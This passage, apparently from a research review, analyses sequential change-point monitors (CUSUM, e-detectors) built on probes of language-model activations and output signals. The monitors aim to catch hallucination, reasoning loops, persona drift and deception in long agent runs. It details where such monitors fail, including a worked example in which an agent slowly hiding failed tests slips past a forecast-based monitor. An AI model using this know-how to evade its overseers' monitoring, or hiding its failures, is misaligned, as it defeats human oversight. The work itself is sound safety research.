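A short argument shows why I, the score's information rate, cannot exceed the KL divergence. Multiply the healthy density f₀ by e^(ωY). Because this factor averages 1 on healthy tokens, the result is also a probability density, g, and ωY = ln(g/f₀). Averaging over tokens after the change gives

I = E₁[ln(g/f₀)] = E₁[ln(f₁/f₀)] − E₁[ln(f₁/g)].

The first term on the right is the KL divergence between the two real distributions. The second is the divergence between the real post-change distribution and g, the distribution for which the score would be ideal. A divergence is never negative, so I is at most the first term, and equals it only when g = f₁.

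In the earlier example, with a shift of 1 and an increment of x − 0.2, ω is 0.4 and g is a normal distribution with mean 0.4. The monitor is therefore in effect tuned to a shift of 0.4 instead of 1. The divergence between the true post-change distribution and g is (1 − 0.4)²/2 = 0.18 nats, and the score loses this amount per token.

For the recurrent score on RAGTruth, ω was 0.95 and the average increment after the onset was 0.82, which gives an information rate of 0.78 nats per token. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of (ln 100)/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. The features contain an estimated 3.5 nats per token, 4.5 times as much as the score.

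### Why recalibration does not help

Recalibrating a classifier often means dividing all its log-odds by a constant, which changes the threshold CUSUM needs but not the information rate. If the increments are roughly normal, the rate is

I = 2m²/σ²,

where m is half the distance between the average scores of good and bad tokens and σ is the standard deviation of the good tokens' scores. Only the ratio m/σ matters.

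Itkin tried several ways to raise this ratio. A more flexible recalibration, which can stretch some parts of the scale more than others, raised the rate only from 0.78 to 0.87. Training the network to keep σ small shrank m in proportion, and the delay, including misses, stayed at about 55 tokens. Itkin then had the language model write each passage five more times and measured how often the new versions contradicted the original. Adding these measurements as features increased the divergence by an estimated 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster.

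Most of the shortfall arises when the detector compresses 33 features into one number, which cuts the information rate by a factor of about four. Running CUSUM on that number cuts the rate by only another factor of 1.1, so even a perfect rule for accumulating it could raise the rate by only about 10%. Accumulating several numbers at once did not help either. CUSUM on the best linear combination of the recurrent network's 64 memory values took 12.7 tokens to detect the change, and a rule that searched for a shift in any direction took 18.1.

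One reason is that hallucination changed the spread of the features more than their averages. The change in averages accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats, and a CUSUM on a single score mainly detects a change in averages. By accumulating evidence about the spread instead, Itkin caught 6.5 percentage points more of the hallucinations than with the best single-token score, but only on text from open-weight models. A linear probe on activations has the same limitation, because its average score does not change if a failure makes the activations more variable without moving their average along the probe's direction. Itkin suggests that internal states might show a clearer shift in averages, but does not test this.

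The minimum delay of 1.3 tokens is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The divergence of 3.5 nats assumes that the features are normal and independent, and this assumption fits badly, since a CUSUM built on it took about 41 tokens to detect the change. An estimate without that assumption gave 2.8 nats and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens. Neighboring tokens also share much of their evidence, which makes the true minimum longer. Lorden's bound is exact only in the limit of very long average run lengths, and an average run length of 100 is short.

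Dependence between tokens also makes the predicted delay of 5.9 tokens too optimistic. The recurrent score changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.94 between one token and the next, so about 22 tokens provide only as much evidence as one independent token. The standard correction for this predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long because the correction applies only when detection takes many times 22 tokens. The observed delay of 11.5 tokens lies between the two predictions, but it covers only the 24% of hallucinations that the detector caught, while both formulas assume a change that lasts until the alarm. The theory is therefore better at explaining why one score is faster than another than at predicting how long a particular monitor will take.

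### How much one conversation can reveal

When each observation carries little evidence, even a whole run may not contain enough for any rule to detect a change. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this on conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reported events, such as deliveries to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations, 12 with constant difficulty and 18 in which the difficulty changed on a schedule.

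The detectors monitored correctness and several properties of the replies, not activations. Consistency measures how often repeated answers to the same question agree, stability measures how similar their wording is, and coherence is high when consecutive reasoning steps don't contradict each other. Şenol tested five detectors, including CUSUM and a moving average, on 20-turn averages of these signals. Şenol used the conversations with constant difficulty to set the thresholds, aiming for a false alarm in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came within 33 turns of a scheduled change.

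Şenol found that models with the whole conversation in their context answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly but only about 10% of those after turn 20, even when the questions did not become harder. The models had therefore also failed in the conversations meant to define normal behavior. For most detector settings, no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms within the limit, and the other signals caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes. Some signals moved the wrong way. GPT-4o-mini's stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The model was giving wrong answers in increasingly similar words, so accumulating evidence of falling stability could not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

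Şenol then replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, which prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes to detect. A CUSUM on accuracy, with settings developed on GPT-4o-mini, caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A rule based on coherence raised alarms in 11 of these conversations for Llama-3 and 16 for Gemma, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 without a change. The first monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, so Şenol also tried a CUSUM without this restriction. Among the conversations in which both signals then raised an alarm, coherence did so before accuracy in 3 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini, 0 of 2 for Llama-3 and 1 of 7 for Gemma. No signal gave a consistent early warning across the models.

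A power analysis shows that short conversations were part of the problem. If accuracy drops by δ from p₀ to p₁, a threshold on the average of n independent answers detects the drop with probability β only if

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁)/√n.

Here α is the false-alarm probability, each z is the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of one answer before and after the drop. For a 20-turn average that starts at 80% accuracy, with α = 5% and β = 80%, the smallest drop detectable in a single check is 0.24. Checking at every turn from 34 to 100 requires a stricter threshold, which raises the smallest detectable drop to 0.38. In simulations of the actual detectors, a drop had to be about 0.5 to be detected 80% of the time in a single conversation, which is larger than the scheduled changes of 0.1 to 0.3.

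No other detector would have changed this much. To limit false alarms to 5% over 100 turns, an e-detector needs a threshold of 2,000, or 7.6 nats of evidence. A drop in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.3 provides 0.58 nats per turn, so it takes about 13 turns to detect. A drop to 0.6 provides 0.10 nats per turn and takes about 73 turns. A drop to 0.7 takes about 270 turns, which is longer than the conversation.

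In Şenol's simulations, averaging over six conversations at the same turn lowered the detectable drop to 0.2, and averaging over 18 lowered it to 0.1. This would suit Xie's proposal to monitor a whole system across many interactions, but an operator could not use the average to identify which run to stop.

An agent run has far more observations if a probe scores every token. Over 148,000 tokens, a 5% limit on false alarms requires 14.9 nats of evidence. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation adds 0.03 nats per token, so CUSUM would need about 480 independent tokens to detect it. If the scores were as strongly correlated as the recurrent scores on RAGTruth, CUSUM would need about 22 times as many tokens, or 10,500. It could therefore detect the shift in a long run, but only if the failure lasted for thousands of tokens.

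### Loops in small reasoning models

Without labeled change points, it is hard to judge whether accumulating evidence helps, as *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* shows. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) monitored a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model whose weights they had rounded to four bits. Such models can get stuck in repetitive reasoning. After an alarm, the software deletes the most recent text, returns the model to an earlier state and lets it continue with settings that discourage repetition.

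The monitor scores overlapping windows of 64 tokens using token probabilities and repeated phrases. It compares each score with scores from correct solutions at a similar position and converts the result into a betting factor. It then keeps a running sum of the factors' logarithms, which resets to zero whenever it would turn negative. Ettifouri and colleagues call the rule "CUSUM-shaped" because the windows depend on each other and nothing guarantees that the bets are fair.

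A monitor cannot rely on token log-probabilities alone. When a model draws a token at random from its own predicted distribution, the average log-probability of that token equals minus the distribution's entropy. The sum of the log-probability and the entropy therefore averages zero whether or not the text makes sense, and adding it up over thousands of tokens produces no trend. When the model is confidently repeating itself, both quantities are near zero and the monitor raises no alarm. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this problem with a score that weights repeated phrases at 0.7 and sudden rises in entropy at 0.3.

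On the MATH-500 problems, the method of Ettifouri and colleagues raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4% over three runs, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. It generated 5% more tokens. Intervening at random left accuracy at 54.6%, but the random interventions occurred in only 9.4% of solutions, compared with 22.6% for the method. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy was 16.6% with the monitor and 16.7% without it.

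In a smaller test on one run of MATH-500, the model solved 281 of the 500 problems with or without the reset, although removing it reduced the number of problems with alarms from 107 to 79. A monitor that checked only for repetition raised 35 alarms, and the model solved 280 problems. This is weak evidence about the reset, because accuracy also depends on whether the model does better after the intervention. Nobody had marked where each solution went wrong, so Ettifouri and colleagues could not measure how many alarms were correct, how many failures the monitor missed or how late the alarms came. They also could not tell whether the monitor failed on Omni-MATH because it missed the errors or because the model could not correct them.

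Activations can make a loop easy to recognize once it has started. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of two larger reasoning models to separate looping text from normal text, with at least 99% accuracy for both models. A monitor with a score that good gains little from accumulating evidence. They instead use CUSUM to predict a loop before it starts, from a subtler shift in activations as the model writes more and more sentences that question its own reasoning.

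### When accumulation pays

Whether accumulating evidence helps depends on how long the trouble lasts compared with (ln γ)/I, the time the score needs to supply enough evidence. Tajer and Heydari prove a version of this for independent observations and known distributions. When the alarm must come within a fixed window after the change and false alarms must be rare, a rule that adds up the evidence in that window almost always succeeds if the window is clearly longer than (ln γ) divided by the KL divergence. If the window stays short while the false-alarm limit becomes stricter, the chance of success may fall to zero. In agent telemetry, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* found that an accumulating monitor's advantage over a memoryless one grew with the number of steps left after the onset.

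The memory also has to suit the length of the failure. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that averaging activations over everything written so far makes each new step count for less. After 99 steps of equal length, the next one contributes 1% of the average. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that hallucination detection from activations got worse with windows longer than about 25 tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a short memory for its probes on harmful content. It trains them on averages over a sliding window, so that one high score is not enough to trigger a detection. During monitoring, it uses an exponential moving average because this requires storing only one number.

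For an agent that writes 148,000 tokens per run, a limit of one false alarm in ten runs requires about 14.2 nats of evidence. A score that provides 0.1 nats per token, which corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations, would reach that total in about 140 independent tokens. That is fast enough if the agent has adopted a bad plan and will follow it for thousands of tokens. If the agent can write a destructive command in ten tokens, the score must provide 1.4 nats per token, a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. The developer would then need a better probe, but accumulation would still help, because a single-token threshold would need a shift of about 3.6 standard deviations to react within ten tokens on average.

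## Are internal states stable before anything goes wrong?

In a healthy run, neighboring scores are correlated, their distribution shifts as the context grows, and each phase of ordinary work, such as planning, calling tools or debugging, has its own typical scores. All three violate the textbook assumption that scores are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Correlation makes a monitor count the same evidence several times. The shifts with context length and phase cause more trouble because they are real changes in the distribution, so a detector that works properly will react to them.

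### What correlation costs

In the simplest correlated series, each score is half the previous one plus fresh noise. Statisticians call such a series autoregressive. Suppose the scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores one token apart then have a correlation of 0.5, scores two tokens apart 0.25, and so on. Per token, the variance of a long sum is

1 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 3,

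compared with 1 for independent scores.

CUSUM's average run length before a false alarm grows like e^(ωh), where h is the threshold. For roughly normal increments, ω is twice the absolute value of their healthy mean, divided by their long-run variance. With the usual increment of x − ½, ω is 1 for independent scores with a variance of 1, and 1/3 for correlated scores with a long-run variance of 3. At a threshold of 9.2, this correlation reduces e^(ωh) from 10,000 to about 22. To restore it, the operator must triple the threshold to 27.6. The sum still climbs by 0.5 per token on average after a change, so the detection delay also triples, from 18 tokens to 55.

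This first-order calculation gets the exponent right but ignores constant factors and the way the sum jumps past the threshold. With those included, the average run length at a threshold of 9.2 would be a few hundred tokens, still far below the 64,000 for independent scores. Real scores can also be much more correlated than assumed here. Itkin's figure for neighboring tokens is 0.94.

A model's activations at different positions in a text stay partly correlated even at long distances. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar activations are at two positions in the same text, after subtracting the average activation over all texts. They used five open models and two standard collections of English text. The similarity fell slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers. It leveled off above zero because each text has its own average activation.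 When they shuffled the tokens' positions within each text, only this constant similarity remained.

Much of the slow decay was traced to features that stay active over many tokens, such as those for the topic of a passage. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate components. Removing one persistent feature from a stretch of text reduced the similarity there by 3% to 13%, while removing a short-lived one changed it by less than 1%.

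Variation that stays constant within a run matters most for an alarm. Suppose a tenth of the variance in a probe's healthy scores comes from differences between runs. The run averages then have a standard deviation of 0.32, and about 6% of healthy runs average more than 0.5 above normal. In those runs the increment x − ½ is positive on average, so CUSUM climbs until it raises a false alarm, and a higher threshold only delays it.

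These measurements cover whole activations of models reading finished text. A probe measures a single direction, which may be more or less persistent than the rest of the activation, so a developer would have to measure how correlated the probe's scores are over time on healthy runs.

### Position, context length and turn

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether activations are stationary by comparing activations at fixed positions across many texts. The estimated number of dimensions the activations occupy rose steadily along the sequence, and the correlation between activations a given distance apart also depended on position. An artificial stationary signal showed neither effect.

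*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) instead limited how much preceding text a model could see. For the small model Pythia-1B, a measure of complexity rose from about 3 to about 8 as the context grew to 32 tokens, then gradually fell to about 6.5 and settled there. A monitor could ignore an opening stretch like this as a warm-up, but it could not ignore a trend that lasts the whole run.

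Even a slight trend can cause a false alarm. If a probe's healthy mean rose by one standard deviation over 100,000 tokens, the rise would be invisible in a plot of a few thousand tokens. But by token 50,000, about a third of the way through an average SWE-Marathon run, the mean would be half a standard deviation above its starting value and CUSUM would begin to climb. Rules that take a maximum also raise more false alarms as the context grows, as Google's probes did on long benign prompts.

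Position can also change how informative a probe is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would emit a marker associated with recognizing a test. Just before the model began to reason, the best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. Later in the reasoning, AUC fell to near chance on two of them. On a third, some probes reached about 0.70 late in the reasoning, and one reached 0.86 shortly after the answer began. A log-likelihood ratio estimated at one position can therefore be wrong at another, even if the average healthy score stays the same.

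A probe also reads one fixed layer, and that layer's role may change during a run. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that models gradually start using deeper layers over the turns of an agent run, in a pattern that depends on the architecture.

The clearest turn-by-turn measurements are of persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the character its developer trained. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played hundreds of characters and as they answered normally. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction that measures how assistant-like a reply is. They then had each model talk with a simulated user for up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects.

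In coding and writing conversations, the models' internal states drifted slightly but stayed within the normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved far outside it. This held for all three models and all three simulated users. A detector with a baseline from coding sessions would therefore raise alarms in many therapy conversations.

Those alarms would not all be false. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave a model a character to play and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But some of the characters far from the assistant end were harmless. The drift raises the risk of failure but is not itself a failure, so an operator has to decide whether it warrants an alarm.

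Much of the movement was also predictable. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. A monitor could therefore compare each reply with what is normal after that kind of message. The experiment did not cover tool output, which makes up most of the text an agent receives.

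Drift can be fast when models talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues (not the Li of *Who Drifted*) in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

These drifts don't change what a probe's score means, but Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that the meaning can change too. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions, then placed the questions after conversations in which the model had claimed to be conscious or had preached about chakras. The probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the subject of the conversation it scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's behavior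 moved in the same direction, and its accuracy on questions about its own consciousness fell from 86% to 36%.

If a probe reverses, a failure lowers its score and pushes CUSUM towards zero, so accumulating more evidence makes detection less likely. But Lampinen and colleagues deliberately chose dramatic role-play. The effect was much weaker after stories presented as fiction, and the smallest model they tested, with four billion parameters, hardly changed. Nobody has measured how often a probe reverses during long coding runs.

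### Change points in healthy reasoning

Healthy reasoning can also change abruptly. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, interrupted reasoning models after each step and asked for an answer. They calculated the entropy of that answer from the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. Entropy is high when many answers seem possible and low when one dominates.

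On 100 problems from mathematics, science, coding and logic, entropy stayed high at first and then dropped sharply. Accuracy was below 20% before the drop and above 60% after it. Depending on the model, the drop came 30% to 34% of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and 52% to 56% of the way through on hard ones. Xu and colleagues aligned the reasoning chains at their steepest drop before averaging them, which makes the average look more abrupt than a typical chain. However, they report that individual chains show the same pattern.

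A CUSUM with one distribution for the uncertain stage and another for the confident stage used this change to decide when to stop the reasoning. Across three models and three test sets, it used about 10% fewer tokens than letting the models finish, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. Stopping at the first high-confidence step used about as many tokens as the CUSUM, but accuracy was only 59.8%. The change is therefore distinct enough for CUSUM to detect while the model is still reasoning.

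The same change can cause false alarms in a safety monitor. If a probe's score depends on how certain the model is, a CUSUM calibrated on the early, uncertain part of a run will raise an alarm in most successful runs. A baseline for each position would not solve this, because the change comes later on harder problems. Halfway through the reasoning, only some healthy runs have switched, so the baseline would mix two very different distributions. The monitor also can't treat falling entropy as a sign of health, because token entropy also falls when a model gets stuck in a loop.

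Xu and colleagues acknowledge that successive entropies depend on each other, but argue that CUSUM still works. They cite a theorem that requires the variance of a sum of n scores to grow more slowly than n². Under this condition, CUSUM-type methods will detect a shift in the mean given enough data, but the theorem does not guarantee that the false-alarm formula still holds. In the autoregressive example, the variance of the sum is about 3n, which easily meets the condition, but the exponent of the average run length is a third of what the formula for independent scores gives. If every run has its own average, the variance of the sum across all runs grows like n², and the condition itself fails.

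Coding agents switch between phases much more often. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, predicted whether an agent's next piece of code would run without errors. They ran the agent's text through a small second model and recorded how improbable each token was under that model. Entropy was high while the agent reasoned in prose and much lower in its tool calls, where the required format leaves little choice of tokens. Using separate statistics for the two phases gave an AUC of 0.76 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems, compared with 0.71 for pooling all the tokens. A monitor that ignores phases is therefore less accurate at spotting failures, and it may also raise false alarms.

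### Monitoring prediction errors

A developer can remove much of the healthy variation by monitoring how far each score is from a forecast based on everything before it. In the autoregressive example, the best forecast is half the previous score. The forecast errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so CUSUM's guarantee on false alarms holds again at a threshold of 9.2.

However, the method does not recover the lost speed, because correlated tokens contain less evidence of a shift no matter how the monitor processes them. After a shift of 1, the first error averages 1, but later errors average only 0.5 because the forecast already includes half the shift. Each later error carries 0.17 nats of evidence, compared with 0.5 nats for an independent score. The delay is about 52 tokens, almost the same as with raw scores and a tripled threshold.

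With stronger correlation, nearly all the evidence comes at the moment of change, because a sudden jump in a smooth score is very surprising. At a correlation of 0.94, the first error after an abrupt shift provides 4.3 nats of evidence and each later one about 0.015 nats. If the first error isn't enough to trigger the alarm, the monitor needs roughly another 300 tokens.

The same idea can apply to whole activations. Lubana and colleagues found that as much as 80% of an activation's variance lies in directions that the previous 500 activations span. This figure overstates how well a monitor could forecast an activation, because they used that activation to find the best combination of the earlier ones. Also, 500 random directions in a 2,500-dimensional space would capture 20% of the variance. The researchers then trained a network that splits each activation into a part it can infer from the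 context and a new part. They assume that the new parts are independent of each other, but concede that they may not be.

The split also suggests that a monitor of prediction errors might miss failures that last. In stories, the inferred part followed the events of the plot, and in conversations it separated the user's words from the assistant's. The new part reacted mainly to individual words and sudden turns. A bad plan or a change of persona lasts for many tokens, so it would probably end up in the inferred part, which the monitor subtracts. This is a guess, because Lubana and colleagues did not test their method on failures.

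A forecast can adapt to harmful drift. Suppose an agent slowly begins to hide failed tests, and the average score of a deception probe rises by 0.01 standard deviations per token. The monitor's forecast is a moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.1. Without noise, the averages are as follows.

| Tokens since the drift began | Score | Forecast | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
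| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 0.10 |

After 500 tokens the score is five standard deviations above normal, but the prediction error has never averaged more than 0.10, so a CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each error stays near zero throughout. If the CUSUM instead compared the score with a fixed baseline of 0, its increments would turn positive after 50 tokens and it would raise an alarm after about 93 tokens.

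Training the forecast only on healthy runs and then freezing it would not keep the drift out. In the example, the weight stays fixed at 0.1, but the drift still enters the forecast through the recent scores. A larger predictor that reads the agent's own text has the same weakness, because once the agent has written something deceptive, the predictor will expect more deception. A developer could restrict the forecast to inputs that the failure is unlikely to affect, such as the task description, the position and the type of tool call, but the forecast would then remove less of the healthy variation. The developer could also monitor the forecast itself and raise an alarm if it leaves the range seen in healthy runs.

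### Baselines for each phase

Suppose a probe's scores average 0 while an agent plans and 0.6 while it debugs. A CUSUM with a single baseline rises by 0.1 per token during debugging, so a stretch of a few hundred tokens is likely to cause a false alarm. The monitor can prevent this by first subtracting 0.6 from the debugging scores.

Some phases are easy to identify. Grotov and Malykh took their phases from the software that runs the agent, which already stores prose and tool calls separately. Planning and debugging have no such labels, but a developer may be able to find them in the activations. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) compressed the activations of a 20-billion-parameter model as it solved mathematics problems, sorted the compressed states into 64 clusters, and merged those into 12 groups. A second language model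 could give the groups meaningful names, and their sequence was a readable account of the reasoning. Clustering the raw activations did not produce a stable account.

With 12 phases and five ranges of context length, there are 60 baselines to estimate, and each needs a lot of data. In the standard example, a baseline that is 0.05 standard deviations too low cuts the average run length from 64,000 tokens to about 28,000. Keeping the typical error to 0.05 takes about 400 independent scores per baseline, or 1,200 tokens at a correlation of 0.5. If run averages also differ by 0.32, as in the earlier example, each baseline needs scores from at least 40 runs, because more tokens from the same run do not average out that run's deviation from the others.

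Phase baselines can also hide a failure that looks like a phase. An agent stuck debugging the same function for 50,000 tokens may produce scores that are normal for debugging. To catch this, the monitor would have to check how long each phase lasts and whether the order of phases makes sense.

### Calibrating on whole runs

A developer can account for healthy variation without modeling it by calibrating the threshold on CUSUM's highest value in each healthy run, much as Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on each run's lowest score. The threshold then accounts for trends and phases as well as correlation, because each run goes through them in its natural order.

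Cutting runs into short blocks and joining blocks from different runs would give more artificial runs to calibrate on, but it would weaken this protection. The artificial runs would keep the correlation between neighboring tokens within each block but lose the order of phases and any trend longer than a block. They would also differ less from one another than real runs do, because each would mix blocks from runs with different averages.

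Whole-run calibration controls false alarms but reduces sensitivity. Suppose debugging drives CUSUM above 30 in 5% of healthy runs. The threshold must then be 30 throughout the run, and a shift of one standard deviation during planning takes about 60 tokens to detect instead of 18. It is therefore best to remove as much healthy variation as possible with forecasts or phase baselines before calibrating on whole runs. Errors in the forecasts or baselines then slow detection but do not invalidate the threshold, as long as new runs resemble the calibration runs.

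### Detecting a change in the conditional law

A forecast of the next score's average captures only part of how the score depends on the past. Lai's generalized CUSUM uses the full conditional distributions, so it can detect failures that leave both the average and the spread of the scores unchanged.

For example, suppose an agent falls into a loop and the correlation between neighboring scores rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while the scores still have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score would be no more likely to cross an alarm threshold than before. But the conditional distribution of the next score, given the previous score x, changes from mean 0.5x and variance 0.75 in a healthy run to mean 0.9x and variance 0.19 in the loop. The KL divergence between these distributions averages 0.42 nats per token, so a CUSUM built on them needs about 22 tokens to accumulate 9.2 nats.

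In this example each conditional distribution has only two unknown numbers, but a real agent's may depend on the phase, the last tool output and thousands of earlier tokens. Xie adds that behavior may keep changing after the change point, so no single post-change distribution would be correct. Xie also warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or adapt, and that the operator may need to suspend the old calibration after an alarm and rebuild it.

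### Gradual and temporary changes

The standard model also assumes that a failure begins at one moment and lasts. For a slow slide with a fixed baseline, CUSUM still works but takes longer. If the average score rises by d per token, the increment x − ½ turns positive after 0.5/d tokens, and the sum then grows with the square of the time. The total delay is about

0.5/d + √(2h/d).

With a threshold of 9.2 and a rise of 0.001 standard deviations per token, CUSUM raises an alarm about 640 tokens after the rise begins. Its estimate of the change point, the last reset before the alarm, would also be misleading, because that reset would probably come hundreds of tokens after the rise began.

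A healthy trend of the same slope would cause a false alarm after the same 640 tokens. The shape of the curve doesn't distinguish healthy drift from harmful drift, so the monitor needs data on how healthy runs of the same kind behave at the same point. A baseline that adapts quickly enough to follow healthy drift will also follow harmful drift.

A model's activations often change temporarily in healthy runs. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Early in each task, they asked the model to write a plan. They later replayed the same actions and observations without the request or the plan, and compared the activations by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. The distance averaged 0.45 just before the first action after the plan and 0.11 one action later.

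Part of the fall may come from the replay, because later messages repeat parts of the plan. In a smaller test with Qwen3 32B, the distance instead grew over the run, to about 0.13. For the Llama model, the number of steps since the plan and the square of that number explained 57.5% of the variation on new tasks in the layer examined most closely, so a baseline that depends on the number of steps since the last planning request would account for much of the effect. Without such a baseline, a rule that reacts to single steps would raise a false alarm after nearly every plan.

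Harmful changes can be temporary too, and CUSUM detects these less well. A shift of one standard deviation that lasts ten tokens raises the sum by about 5, short of the threshold of 9.2, and the next ten healthy tokens bring it back to zero. If an agent misbehaves for ten tokens out of every 40, the sum starts each episode at zero and may not trigger an alarm for a long time. A second CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the average over each 40-token cycle, would raise the alarm after roughly 300 tokens, or about seven episodes.

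The episodes can also follow the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues had Gemma play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, and the factuality probe flipped back and forth as the model changed sides. An average over both sides would have shown little change, although the scores within each turn were far apart. To detect a failure tied to a role or a type of action, the developer would have to keep a separate sum for each one, so that healthy turns in one do not offset the evidence from another.

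## Can normal behaviour be known in advance?

The proofs that CUSUM is optimal assume that the developer knows the pre-change distribution exactly. In practice the developer has to estimate it from data, and the estimate would be slightly wrong even if healthy scores never drifted within a run. The data can come from earlier healthy runs, the start of the same run, or a moving window of recent tokens.

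### How a small error causes false alarms

For scores with a standard deviation of 1, CUSUM adds x − m − ½ at each token, where m is the estimated healthy mean. If m is too low by 0.25, every healthy token adds 0.25 too much, as if the true mean had permanently shifted by that amount. JMP, a maker of statistics software, lists average run lengths for a CUSUM with a threshold of 5. The chart raises an alarm after an average of 465 observations with no shift, 139 with a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, and 38 with a shift of 0.5. Errors of the same size in m would produce false alarms about that often.

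Long runs need a higher threshold, which increases the effect of an error in the baseline because the error affects the CUSUM statistic at every token as it climbs towards the threshold. The table below is for a CUSUM with a threshold of about 12.4, which gives an average run length of 1.5 million independent tokens if the baseline is right. The third column is the chance of a false alarm in a run of 148,000 tokens, and the last is the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

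| Error in the baseline mean | Average run length | False alarm in one run | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too high | 15.6 million | 1% | 31 |
| None | 1.5 million | 9% | 25 |
| 0.05 too low | 480,000 | 27% | 23 |
| 0.1 too low | 157,000 | 61% | 21 |
| 0.25 too low | 6,900 | nearly certain | 17 |

If the developer underestimates the standard deviation by 10%, the average run length also falls to about 157,000.

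In all these cases the sum still tends to fall on healthy data, because the errors are smaller than the ½ that the rule subtracts. A CUSUM built for faint failures tolerates less error. One designed for a shift of 0.25 subtracts only 0.125 beyond the baseline, so if the baseline is 0.15 too low, the sum climbs by an average of 0.025 per healthy token. With its threshold set for an average run length of 1.5 million tokens, it would raise a false alarm after about 1,000.

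Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated this problem for a CUSUM with a nominal average run length of 100. Even with 1,000 baseline observations, the actual average run length varied widely between baselines. The formula behind the table above puts it between about 75 and 134 for 95% of baselines. They also point out that an operator usually estimates the baseline once and reuses it. If one baseline serves 10,000 agent runs, an unlucky estimate raises the false-alarm rate for all of them, even if the average over many possible baselines is acceptable.

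Their remedy raises the threshold enough to cover most unlucky baselines. The developer resamples the baseline data many times and estimates a new mean from each resample. For each, the developer compares the threshold chosen using that mean with the one needed on the original data. The monitor then uses a threshold high enough to cover the shortfall in, say, 90% of the resamples. In the example above, with a baseline of 1,000 independent tokens, the threshold would rise from 12.4 to 13.4 and the delay from 25 tokens to 27. With a baseline of 100 tokens, they would rise to 16.2 and 33. For a language model, the developer should resample whole runs, since tokens within a run are correlated.

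Baselines large enough for manufacturing may be too small for monitoring a language model. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 groups of baseline measurements when a chart needs a firm guarantee. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that, with an estimated variance, 50 groups of five were enough to bring the alarm limits close to their ideal values. But that chart allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 samples, and an agent with 148,000 tokens per run would need a far lower false alarm rate.

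### Baselines from earlier healthy runs

The most common source for a baseline of normal behaviour is a collection of past runs that went well. *SafeDream* (2026), a monitor for attacks that build up over several turns of a conversation, gives each turn a risk score, converts it to log-odds, subtracts the average log-odds in benign conversations, and feeds the result into CUSUM. Because it subtracts only the average, the sum does not tend to fall on benign data, even when the baseline is perfect. For independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 10, random variation would cause a false alarm after about 125 turns. A short conversation may end before then, but a long agent run would not.

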